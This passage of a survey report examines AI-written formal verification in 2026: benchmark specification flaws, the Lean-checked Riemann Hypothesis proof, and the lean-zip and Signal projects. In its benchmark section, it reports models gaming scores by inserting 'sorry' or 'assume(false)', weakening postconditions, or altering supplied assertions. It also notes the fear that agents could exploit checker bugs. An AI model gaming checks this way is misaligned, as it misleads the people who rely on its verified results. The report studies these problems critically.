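The model passes a task only if *A* = 1 and the verifier accepts the code. For sorting, if a model specifies only that the output must be in order, the verifier would still accept a program that always returns an empty list. But the specification would cover only one of the two requirements, so the model would score *A* = 1/2 and fail the task.

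Qian and colleagues conclude that specifications remain "a major bottleneck". More detailed specifications did not always help, because they can also give the model more to prove. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, using a method that first breaks the request into separate constraints. Agarwal and colleagues' results in Verus-SpecGym also suggest that specifications are a bottleneck.

### Faults in the benchmarks

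CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 tasks, is stricter because the model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a human-written reference specification, then write code and prove it correct. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the benchmark and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all. Earlier automated testing had flagged only 18 tasks.

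In 48 of the 80, the mistake was a slip in writing Lean, most commonly "and" in place of "if ... then". For example, "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest item" is a sensible specification. But "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest item" is false for an empty list, so no program that has to accept every list can meet it. Another 21 specifications reflected a misreading of the request. Four of the 161 tasks were impossible as set, two of them because they depended on unsolved mathematical conjectures. One of the four was already among the 80. In 13 tasks, the request had a second reasonable meaning, which the scoring rejected.

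Writing a proof doesn't reliably expose such errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the flawed specifications. The equivalence test also has a flaw, because it treats any two specifications that no program can meet as equivalent.

By Sosso and colleagues' count, Claude completed 151 of the 157 feasible tasks, or 96.2 per cent, in at least one of two runs. For that count, the AI agents themselves judged whether a specification was a fair reading of the request, and the researchers then inspected those judgments. Under CLEVER's equivalence test, the count for the same runs is 60. Much of the gap comes from wrong reference specifications, but not all of it. On the 80 tasks with a sound reference, Claude wrote an apparently valid specification for 78 and passed the equivalence test on 65.

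Bursuc and colleagues also found weak specifications in the vericoding benchmark. In a small random sample of successful answers, they judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated from another language. A correct answer to such a task solves a different problem from the one intended. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a useful second check, which is to compile the verified Dafny programs to Python and run them on the original problems' tests.

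Models can also raise their scores by adding assumptions or weakening the specification. Bursuc and colleagues screened answers for "sorry" in Lean, for "assume(false)", from which anything follows, in the automated verifiers, and for postconditions reduced to "true". *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that agents tried to modify assertions the developers had supplied. The choice of rules can change a result. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT*, one setup with Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks by the benchmark's rules, but only 89 by a stricter count that excluded solutions using disallowed axioms.

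A tool can also alter the task by accident. In the experiments for *SpecAgent* (2026), a rival tool had to retype each C program to add a specification, and in doing so it changed the code of two real projects. Ye and colleagues prevent this in Vero by copying only the permitted parts of an answer into a clean version of the project.

Solutions to popular exercises are online, and a model may have memorised them. Ye and colleagues wrote new Lean versions of existing software for Vero, so there were no published Lean proofs to memorise. Faria and colleagues checked for memorisation by testing GPT-4, whose training ended before their source collections appeared. Without repair rounds, it solved 29.1 per cent of the programs, compared with 36.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, and they concluded that the risk was low. With repair rounds, the scores were 34.5 and 70.0 per cent. They attribute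 the wider gap to GPT-4's poor use of error messages, which is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out that GPT-5.2 had memorised some solutions.

Most of the programs are also short. Bursuc and colleagues say their tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code. *SpecAgent* uses C programs from SV-COMP, a long-running verification competition. They average 28 lines, and the paper calls them mainly toy examples. SWE-Proof, which is built on a benchmark of real software repairs, has a median specification of 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. But length is a poor guide to difficulty, since the reference solution needed no proof hints in 243 of SWE-Proof's 500 tasks.

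Even tasks taken from real projects can be easier than the original work. The best agent on VeruSAGE-Bench solved over 80 per cent of its 849 proof tasks, which come from eight verified Rust systems. *SeVerus* (2026) questions how far that result applies to a new project, where nobody has yet written the supporting lemmas and other proof material that such benchmarks can provide.

These benchmarks also have a selection effect, because they can include only tasks that somebody managed to specify. Shefer and colleagues left out some HumanEval problems because the specification would have repeated the code. In March 2026 the startup Axiom announced high scores on a code-verification benchmark (*AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*, The Indian Express, 2026). In the same report, Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cautions that it isn't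 always possible to specify what correct code means.

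## Case reports in mathematics: AI proofs too long for people to read

Mathematicians have long agreed on what the Riemann Hypothesis claims, so a proof of it avoids most of the specification problems that weaken the code benchmarks. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and, in place of a paper, about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Since nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, their confidence came from checks that computers ran and from a few lines that people had read long before.

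### The hypothesis and the proof

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, this is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + ...

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that those other zeros all have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average distribution. *Claude face à Riemann*, a French news article on menow.fr, explains that checking huge numbers of individual cases could never settle the question, which needed a general proof.

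According to a Japanese report, Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge says serious work began on 6 October. The breakthrough came on 15 November from combining several existing methods, and a day later the argument covered a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. He says he set the direction, while Claude suggested important ideas for combining the methods. Some of these methods lie outside his field, and he admits that he does not fully understand them. In a note quoted by Mint (2026), he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

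He also wrote that his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at ten minutes a page, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would take almost 24 years.

In August, Claude had produced a smaller result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic reported at the time that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work to understand it, while Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, wrote a Lean version that passed Comparator, the statement-comparison tool. In November, the machine check came first, and people had to leave most of the studying for later.

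Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the news. According to an Associated Press report in Mint, Alpöge asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the proof, because the company was about to list on the stock market. This interest is a good reason to prefer checks that don't depend on trusting Anthropic.

### What each check could catch

The communities applied four criteria: the formal statement must be right, the library must compile, the code must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid. These criteria appeared on the Xena Project blog on 12 November, eight days before the release, so nobody tailored them to this proof.

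Much of the detailed evidence comes from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a log by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland. Most of his checks finished on the day of the release.

| Check | What it could catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Errors and missing parts | No errors |
| Compare the Mathlib files used with the official ones | An altered definition | Identical, byte for byte |
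| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Hidden assumptions and gaps | Only the three standard axioms |
| Replay every file through Lean's official kernel | Theorems that had bypassed the kernel | No rejections |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Bugs in the official kernel | Accepted |
| lean4lean, file by file | Bugs in the official kernel | Accepted |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Bugs in the kernel and flaws in Lean's logic | Accepted |
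| con-leche's statement comparison | A proof of a different theorem | All five theorems match |
| Comparator, from start to finish | A different theorem, extra axioms or an invalid proof | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running on 22 November |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | An invalid proof, away from the original source code | Still running on 22 November |

Compiling a Lean library can run code from its source files, and hostile code could in principle interfere with the result. The communities therefore had the checkers work on an export, a plain listing of the definitions and proofs that contains nothing to execute. The export takes up 61.6 gigabytes unpacked, and dozens of people obtained the same one by compiling the library themselves. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so a tool built on Claude helped to test Claude's proof, but anyone with the same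 export can repeat the tests without that tool.

Readers can check the list of axioms to make sure that a library doesn't assume the result it is meant to prove. If "the Riemann Hypothesis is true" were added as an axiom, the proof would be one line long and every kernel would accept it. Lean's three standard axioms are much more modest. They let a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, pick an item from any collection that isn't empty, and treat items as equal once a rule has grouped them together.

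Independent checkers mattered more than they would have a year earlier. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding software bugs in 2026, and that there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug because that was easier than writing the proof. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless asked to, but nobody could have searched 17 million lines by eye for such an exploit.

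Nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, accepted the export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Lean4lean accepted 175,182 files at its normal settings. The other five contained calculations that exceeded its step limit, and they passed after Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche accepted 1,468,418 declarations (individual definitions and theorems) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

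Breitner had only just created con-leche, the newest of these checkers. He began at the end of July with a prototype that justified each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. When Lean infers that 3 is a natural number, for example, the prototype also had to show that the set representing 3 is a member of the set representing the natural numbers. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, so he abandoned it. Con-leche instead comes with a general proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This also covers a possible flaw in Lean's logic. But con-leche is built with Lean, so it relies on Lean's compiler. Nanoda doesn't, so it is useful to have both. Carneiro's lean4lean is also meant to have a full correctness proof, but in early December Breitner knew only of rumours that an AI system had completed the theoretical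 part of that proof.

The records differ slightly on con-ron, another checker with a correctness proof. In Sutherland's log of 20 November, the con-ron version bundled with Lean declined to check the proof, rather than rejecting it, because it did not support one kind of definition that the proof uses. The bundled version of con-leche declined for the same reason, but a newer version accepted the proof. The communities' statement of 21 November lists con-ron among the checkers that had checked the export, presumably also in a newer version.

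Their statement also lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But according to a Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана*, this run and the complete Comparator run were still marked as unfinished in Sutherland's log on 22 November. Someone else may have completed the kernel run first. The discrepancy makes little difference to the verdict, because the official kernel had already replayed every file in compiled form and other checkers had accepted the export.

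### The statement was already in Mathlib

All of these programs could have accepted a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. What rules that out is a definition that was in Mathlib before the proof existed. In ordinary notation it reads:

For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any *n* = 0, 1, 2, ..., then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Setting *n* to 0, 1 and 2 gives −2, −4 and −6, so this condition excludes the known zeros at the negative even numbers. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because a Lean function must return a value for every input, but ζ(1) has no value in ordinary mathematics (the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit).

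A number theorist can compare that sentence with a textbook in a minute. Checking that Lean's "riemannZeta" is the zeta function is harder. If it were some function that is never zero, the sentence would look the same and be trivially true. Mathlib therefore also contains proofs of the function's known properties, such as that it equals the infinite sum wherever the sum converges, and a wrong function would almost certainly lack at least one of these properties.

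*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project behind these definitions. Loeffler and Stoll used the same theory to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet, which implies, for instance, that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. This was a serious test of the definitions, because nobody can get far towards proving a deep theorem about primes with the wrong functions. The work was published in July 2025, sixteen months before Alpöge's release, so neither Loeffler and Stoll nor Claude could have shaped the statement to suit Claude's proof.

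To connect the old statement to the new proof, volunteers wrote a short trusted file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode both confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly the theorem in that file. The release could still have included a modified Mathlib with a different zeta function, but Sutherland found all 8,322 Mathlib files identical to the official ones. Head Topics reports that he also looked at whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is another way to test the definition.

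The four other main theorems include the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The proof does not settle the claims about much wider families that mathematicians also call the "generalised Riemann hypothesis".

### Understanding, publication and the prize

Before AI systems wrote Lean, mathematicians mostly used it on proofs that somebody already understood. Lean's June slides describe the challenge Peter Scholze set in 2020, when he asked for a formal proof of one of his own theorems. He had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019 and still had small doubts about it. Alpöge had the opposite problem, because he had a proof that the checkers accepted but had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

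People began working on an explanation at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent reading guide, divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is proving an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The limit holds on long stretches of numbers, each from some *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would contradict the limit in those stretches, so no such zero can exist. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about the line where the real part is 1/2, which also rules out zeros on the other side.

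For the guide, the kernel checked the later steps separately, with the limit on the sums as an explicit assumption. That limit depends on several advanced areas of number theory. The checkers accepted its proof along with the rest, but the guide mostly points readers to the relevant Lean code for it. A reader who knows only the outline is far from being able to reconstruct the argument or use its ideas elsewhere.

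The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. Alpöge's own note largely supports the objection about understanding. The association also writes that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. That is strictly true, because every check depends on software and hardware. But mathematicians can't be fully certain of long proofs that people write and referee either, and few of those have had this many separate checks.

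In June, mathematicians had tried to set rules for such cases. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) holds that responsibility for a published result stays with its human authors, and that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments that automated tools produce. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, as has the Mathlib Initiative, which two months later endorsed the statement certifying Alpöge's proof. The two endorsements are compatible because the certificate concerns whether the theorem is true, while the declaration mainly concerns mathematicians' other obligations to one another. Alpöge plans to simplify the argument and write a readable version.

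The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then at least two years, then general acceptance among mathematicians, so it cannot award the prize before late 2028. A library on a personal website presumably doesn't count as publication. Unwire.hk also reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has released a draft explaining the methods, which may help the proof gain acceptance.

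### Other machine-checked results of autumn 2026

The Riemann case had unusually good conditions because other people had written and vetted a short formal statement in advance. Other recent cases differ on this point.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Its formal statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so someone who has never seen Lean could probably follow it with a little help. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a 9 September post on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions that Anthropic had fully formalised the theorem the week before and that this "hardly caused a stir". The formalisation was an impressive feat of translation, but mathematicians had accepted a human proof decades earlier, so few people doubted the theorem.

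The day before that post, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that is also on the Clay Institute's list. OpenAI formalised its results in Lean. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described work with Alpöge on related questions. They had Lean proofs of the three results they made public, and held back another because its verification had not finished. The blog's author concludes that researchers can now also use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up for people to read.

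A formal statement about fluids is much harder to judge than Fermat's because it has to define the flow, the pressure, what it means for a solution to be smooth, and which starting conditions count. When a reader of the blog asked how much confidence a Lean certificate deserves, another answered that a mistake in the formal statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, and that "presumably" someone had checked the statement carefully by now. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the communities documented who had vetted the statement and how they compared it with the proof, so readers don't have to assume that someone checked it.

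In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of which it had formalised. For each one, readers have to find out whether a Lean proof exists and which of the manuscript's claims it covers. Manuscripts without a Lean proof still need human referees, who have a lot to check in a release this large.

Axiom's translation of the Stacks Project is the hardest of these cases to judge from a formal check alone. The Stacks Project is an open reference work, started by the mathematician Johan de Jong in 2005, covering undergraduate algebra to advanced geometry. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Axiom's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 per page. The resulting library is nearly as long as the Riemann proof.

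Strange definitions within the Riemann library do no harm as long as its final theorem is stated using only Mathlib's definitions. In the Stacks Project, the definitions are part of the product. There are thousands of them, later ones build on earlier ones, and each has to mean what the original text means. Suppose a mistake made the definition of one kind of geometric object impossible to satisfy. Every theorem beginning "let X be an object of this kind" would then be easy to prove, because no such X would exist, and the kernel would accept the proofs. Such an error may show up when a later proof needs an example of the object, but a definition that is only slightly too narrow or too broad could go unnoticed for longer.

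Axiom's Ashwin Swaminathan says the library gives researchers in algebraic geometry a foundation for verifying new work. If so, errors in its definitions would carry over into that work. The kernel checks the proofs, but only people who know both the mathematics and Lean can judge whether the translation is faithful. For now, the public evidence that it is faithful is mainly the company's announcement. Independent use of the library will be a better test, much as Dirichlet's theorem was for Loeffler and Stoll's definitions.

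### What a reader without Lean can confirm

No untrained person proved a theorem in any of these cases. Claude did much of the work on the Riemann proof, but a professional mathematician at the company that makes Claude directed it. Menow.fr warns that the published documents contain no procedure that someone with an ordinary subscription could follow to get a similar result. Specialists wrote the formal statement, developed the checkers and ran most of the documented checks.

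Non-specialists can do more with this proof than with a conventional proof of the same difficulty. Sutherland published the exported proof, the commands for checking it, and digital fingerprints that show whether a downloaded copy is intact. Running the commands takes no knowledge of number theory, but it does require Lean and about 70 gigabytes of disk space and 100 gigabytes of memory. Most home computers have far less memory than that, but a rented server would do. The fastest check needs about half as much memory. Someone who runs the commands and sees "accepts" has confirmed only that this program accepts this file. To know that the file is about the Riemann Hypothesis, they must either learn to read the definition, including how "riemannZeta" is defined, or trust the people who vetted it.

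Most readers who accept a machine-checked proof are trusting that several groups of people didn't all make the same mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* tells a general audience that separately written kernels are unlikely to share the same bug. But using several kernels doesn't help readers check that the formal statement says what was intended. As a commenter on the Computational Complexity post writes, "unless you know lean, you don't know what you have formalized."

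An amateur who gets a Lean proof from a chatbot is in a much weaker position than a reader of the Riemann news. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have a proof, tells them to put the code in a project that fixes the versions of Lean and Mathlib, so that others can compile it, and to make sure Lean is really checking the proof. A patient beginner could do that with an AI system's help. But dozens of volunteers compiled Alpöge's library within a day because it was supposed to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. An obscure theorem is unlikely to attract any volunteers. Its formal statement probably won't be in Mathlib either, so the same chatbot will often have written both the statement and the proof.

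## Case reports in software: lean-zip, Signal and other real code

The Riemann Hypothesis had a vetted formal statement before it had a proof, but software projects seldom start with one, so someone has to write the specification first. In 2026 several teams produced specifications for real code and had AI systems write most of the proofs. The teams differed mainly in how much of the specification they also left to the AI.

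### The expert as project manager

In 2025 an AI agent still needed an expert to guide it. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how one of the company's researchers used Claude Code to formalise in Lean his own 2009 paper about programs that do several things at once. He avoided writing Lean himself and acted as what he calls a project manager. He asked Claude for a plan, told it when to start each stage, had it state theorems before proving them, and stepped in when it got stuck.

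Claude got about halfway through the plan, in 2,535 lines of Lean, and the researcher thinks he would have been faster by hand. The worst problems were rare conceptual mistakes that produced no error message. Claude wrote its misunderstanding into code comments, then treated those comments as true in later rounds. Correcting this required experience with theorem proving. More than half of the code consisted of definitions. Lean can't check whether definitions match the paper, and the researcher trusted Claude's less than he would have trusted an expert's.

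This is one person's experience with one project, a theory about programs rather than a program that people run. But he recorded what help Claude needed, which most later accounts describe only briefly.

### lean-zip: a compression library rewritten and proved

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, posted at the end of February 2026, de Moura (2026) described an experiment by Kim Morrison, a colleague at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Claude, with no special training for theorem proving, converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into a Lean library called lean-zip. Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. By the time of the post, it had started on a faster version, with a proof that the two agree.

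AI produced both the code and the proof. The theorems are about the new Lean code and guarantee nothing about the C library that many programs still use.

In plain words, the main theorem is:

Compressing any sequence of fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte) at any compression level and then decompressing the result returns the original bytes.

For example, a compressor might store "aaaaaaaa" as "a, eight times". The theorem guarantees that decompression returns exactly eight a's, and that it also restores every other input below the limit exactly.

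The limit comes from the way Claude built the proof. Lean normally accepts a function only if it is certain to finish, and one way to ensure this is a countdown, known as fuel, that stops the function at zero. The proof then has to show that the fuel lasts long enough, and Claude chose a limit on the input that made this work. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. In a later version, shown in Lean's June slides, the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size. Such a limit can stop a "zip bomb", a small file that expands until it overwhelms the computer.

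Many programmers could follow this theorem with a little help. It is a good specification, but it leaves gaps like those in the sorting example. A program that returns its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy it. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or other programs to be able to open it. It also doesn't cover data that other programs compressed, which is most of what people download. The evidence for compatibility with other programs comes from the test suite.

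De Moura writes that Claude worked with "minimal human guidance". *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) counts about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 accepted batches of changes between 19 February and 22 April, or roughly ten sessions a day. In his interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura says that Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, wrote a very complicated prompt for the work. An ordinary programmer would have trouble writing that prompt, and more trouble judging whether the resulting theorems were the right ones.

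De Moura's March slides describe a project of his own in which people did even less. Ten AI agents built Radix, a small programming language inside Lean, in one weekend. They produced about 7,400 lines and 52 theorems, and he wrote none of the code. But he designed Lean, so he is far from an ordinary user.

### Two bugs outside the proof

In April the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a weekend of fuzzing lean-zip. Its author deleted the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, in case signs that the code was verified made Claude give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. Their 105,823,818 runs exposed two bugs, and a 156-byte ZIP file is enough to trigger either one.

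The denial-of-service vulnerability is in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive lists the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip uses that number without comparing it with the size of the archive. If a tiny archive lists a file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), lean-zip tries to allocate that much memory and crashes. An attacker could therefore stop a service that uses lean-zip by sending it one small file. The ordinary unzip program checks the listed size before using it.

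The heap overflow is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit machine number can't go above 2^64 − 1, and a larger result wraps round to zero and continues from there, like a car's mileage counter. For the largest possible *n*, the sum is

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23.

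The program then has 23 bytes of space but reads in data as if it had room for 2^64 − 1 bytes. The extra data overwrites neighbouring memory, and attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers only two functions, one that compresses bytes already in memory and one that decompresses them. Other code opens the archive and trusts its size field, and nobody had proved any theorem about that code. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so the theorem establishes what the two functions return only if the runtime executes them as Lean defines them. The overflow also differs from a kernel bug, since nothing in the post suggests that it let a false proof through.

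That distinction doesn't help someone whose server has crashed, and publicity for lean-zip had obscured it. De Moura announced in his March slides that AI had proved the code correct "for every possible input", though a later slide showed the theorem with its one-gibibyte limit.

The more remarkable result, according to the post, is that the fuzzers found no memory errors in the Lean code itself. Much of this is due to Lean's design, which prevents most such errors whether or not anyone proves theorems. The fuzzing therefore provides little evidence about the main theorem. The post's comparison with the CompCert compiler is better evidence that proofs help. Random testing of CompCert in 2011 found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps, but found some in the unverified part that reads the source code.

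### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that it had used to verify parts of libsignal, the library that implements the encryption in the messaging app Signal. Unlike Morrison, who had AI rewrite the code, DeepMind's team took the library as Signal's engineers had written it and compiled it for Arm processors running Linux. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the proofs are about the resulting machine code.

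Because the team verified the compiled machine instructions, they did not have to trust the compiler. Any error it introduced would be in the instructions they checked. But they needed a formal description of what each processor instruction does and how memory and Linux processes behave. Agents wrote the first version of that description. The agents and the team then drafted specifications for the cryptography, which led to about 1.2 million lines of Lean reasoning about the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect the protocol to the machine instructions.

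According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs cover two parts of the protocol, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so a thief who copies the keys from someone's phone at noon should not be able to work out the keys for that morning's messages. The thief should also lose access to later messages once the two phones have exchanged fresh secrets, as long as he can't get back into the phone.

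People were more involved in the specifications than in the proofs. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), which quotes DeepMind at length, reports that researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on the Gemini Carbon model then wrote the proofs, audited them and flagged one per cent of the codebase for people to recheck. The project took four weeks.

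DeepMind's researchers write in their paper, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that most of their effort went into specifications and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". One of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, told Wired that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs. He compared that to letting it take exams it had written itself, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*.

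According to Libnanews' figures, the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. That is a very good ratio, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read. At a guessed rate of 100 lines an hour, it would take 260 hours for one reader who knew cryptography, Arm processors and Lean. The one per cent figure is harder to interpret. If it means one per cent of all the Lean, that is about 65,000 lines, or about two and a half times the trusted part.

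#### Would the specification catch a real bug?

The team also tested whether their specifications were strong enough to reject bad code. They reintroduced two real bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, into an isolated copy of the library. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports only that the faulty versions could not be verified. A proof of insecurity is stronger evidence than a failed verification, which may only mean that the proof was too hard for the agents to find.

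It was a good test, and other specification writers could copy it with little effort. But it covered only two bugs, and the team knew about both, so it can't show how many unfamiliar kinds of bug the specifications would miss.

#### What the proof takes for granted

The proofs assume that the low-level cryptographic components are correct. Each component has a contract, a statement of what it is supposed to do, and the proofs use this contract in place of the component's code. For example, the contract for an encryption function might be that the right key recovers the message and that nobody without the key learns anything about the message. If the function's code broke this contract, the theorem about the protocol would still be valid, but it would not apply to the real program.

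Some limits come from the protocol itself. PQXDH is meant to keep messages secret even from someone with a future quantum computer. But Libnanews points out that its check of who is at the other end still depends on a classical assumption, which such a computer might break.

The proof also leaves out most of the app. Tom's Hardware notes that it probably wouldn't catch a doctored version of Signal with extra code that copies messages, but still concludes that "Signal is safe". ETV Bharat's headline says AI proved that WhatsApp's encryption works too. WhatsApp bases its encryption on the same protocol, but the proof covers only one compiled build of Signal's own library. Galois had complained that caveats get lost when results pass from specialists to publicists, and in this case it was happening within a day.

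The analysis found no new vulnerabilities, so Signal users don't have to do anything. They are at most indirect users of formal verification. It gives them a somewhat better reason to trust the encryption, but few of them will ever hear about it.

#### A head start and an unknown price

Four weeks is very short next to the 20 person-years for seL4, but the team had relevant expertise, and other people had already verified smaller parts of Signal's code. The team included Jonathan Katz, a well-known cryptographer, and Tej Chajed, who researches verified systems, according to HeadTopics' *Google DeepMind、Signalプロトコルの機械コードを数か月で形式的検証済み*. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of one new component, which Signal's engineers maintain as part of their normal work. In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO launched Signal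 Shot, a public project to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app.

DeepMind did the work for Signal free of charge, and Infobae reports that Google declined to disclose what it cost. Without that figure, nobody outside Google can tell whether a company with less well-known code could afford the same work. Infobae also reports that Chaudhuri thinks the method is still far from working for all the world's software.

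### Lean Squad: agents that also choose the theorems

Don Syme is a principal researcher at GitHub Next, the research group of the code-hosting company GitHub. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) asks whether AI can automate formal verification from start to finish with almost no human labour, which is roughly what Chaudhuri wants to avoid. Lean Squad's agents study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean. On three real codebases, they produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in the software that flies a drone.

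The agents decided which theorems to prove, and Syme's summary doesn't mention anyone judging whether those theorems mattered. The count of 1,200 is therefore evidence that the agents were productive, but not that their work was useful. Even a trivial theorem about a sorting function, such as "sorting an empty list gives an empty list", would add one to the count.

The bugs are much better evidence than the proved theorems. The drone's developers can confirm a bug by running the software on the input that triggers it, without reading any Lean. If the software misbehaves, the specification was useful, whoever wrote it. The developers learn less when the agents prove forty theorems about a file and find no bugs, because the file may be correct or the agents may have proved only what was easy. Lean Squad is therefore more convincing as a way to find bugs than as a way to rule them out.

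Lean proofs also cover only what is described in Lean. Someone has to describe a program written in another language in Lean first, and if that description is inaccurate, the theorem guarantees nothing about the program. AlphaProof Code deals with this by describing the processor and then verifying the actual instructions. Few projects could manage 5.3 million lines of proof for that purpose, even if a machine writes them.

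### Smaller teams with several agents

*SafeJIT* (2026) comes closest to repeating the Galois experiment a year later, with a real program and better models. SafeJIT is a just-in-time engine, which translates a program into machine code while it runs. One researcher guided AI agents, which wrote almost all of the code and the proof in four weeks. The proof is about 75 times as long as the C code, compared with about 23 times for seL4. That length would once have ruled the project out, but *SafeJIT* reports that proofs made of many mechanical steps are now easy to produce. The theorem covers only safety, so it rules out certain dangerous behaviour but does not prove that the engine computes the right answer.

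Specifications also made the work faster. The proof for each function relies only on the specifications of the functions it calls, so different agents could work on different proofs at the same time. Once the specifications were in place, the agents took three days to finish the remaining functions. They used a machine with 128 processor cores, and some single proofs took tens of minutes of processor time to check.

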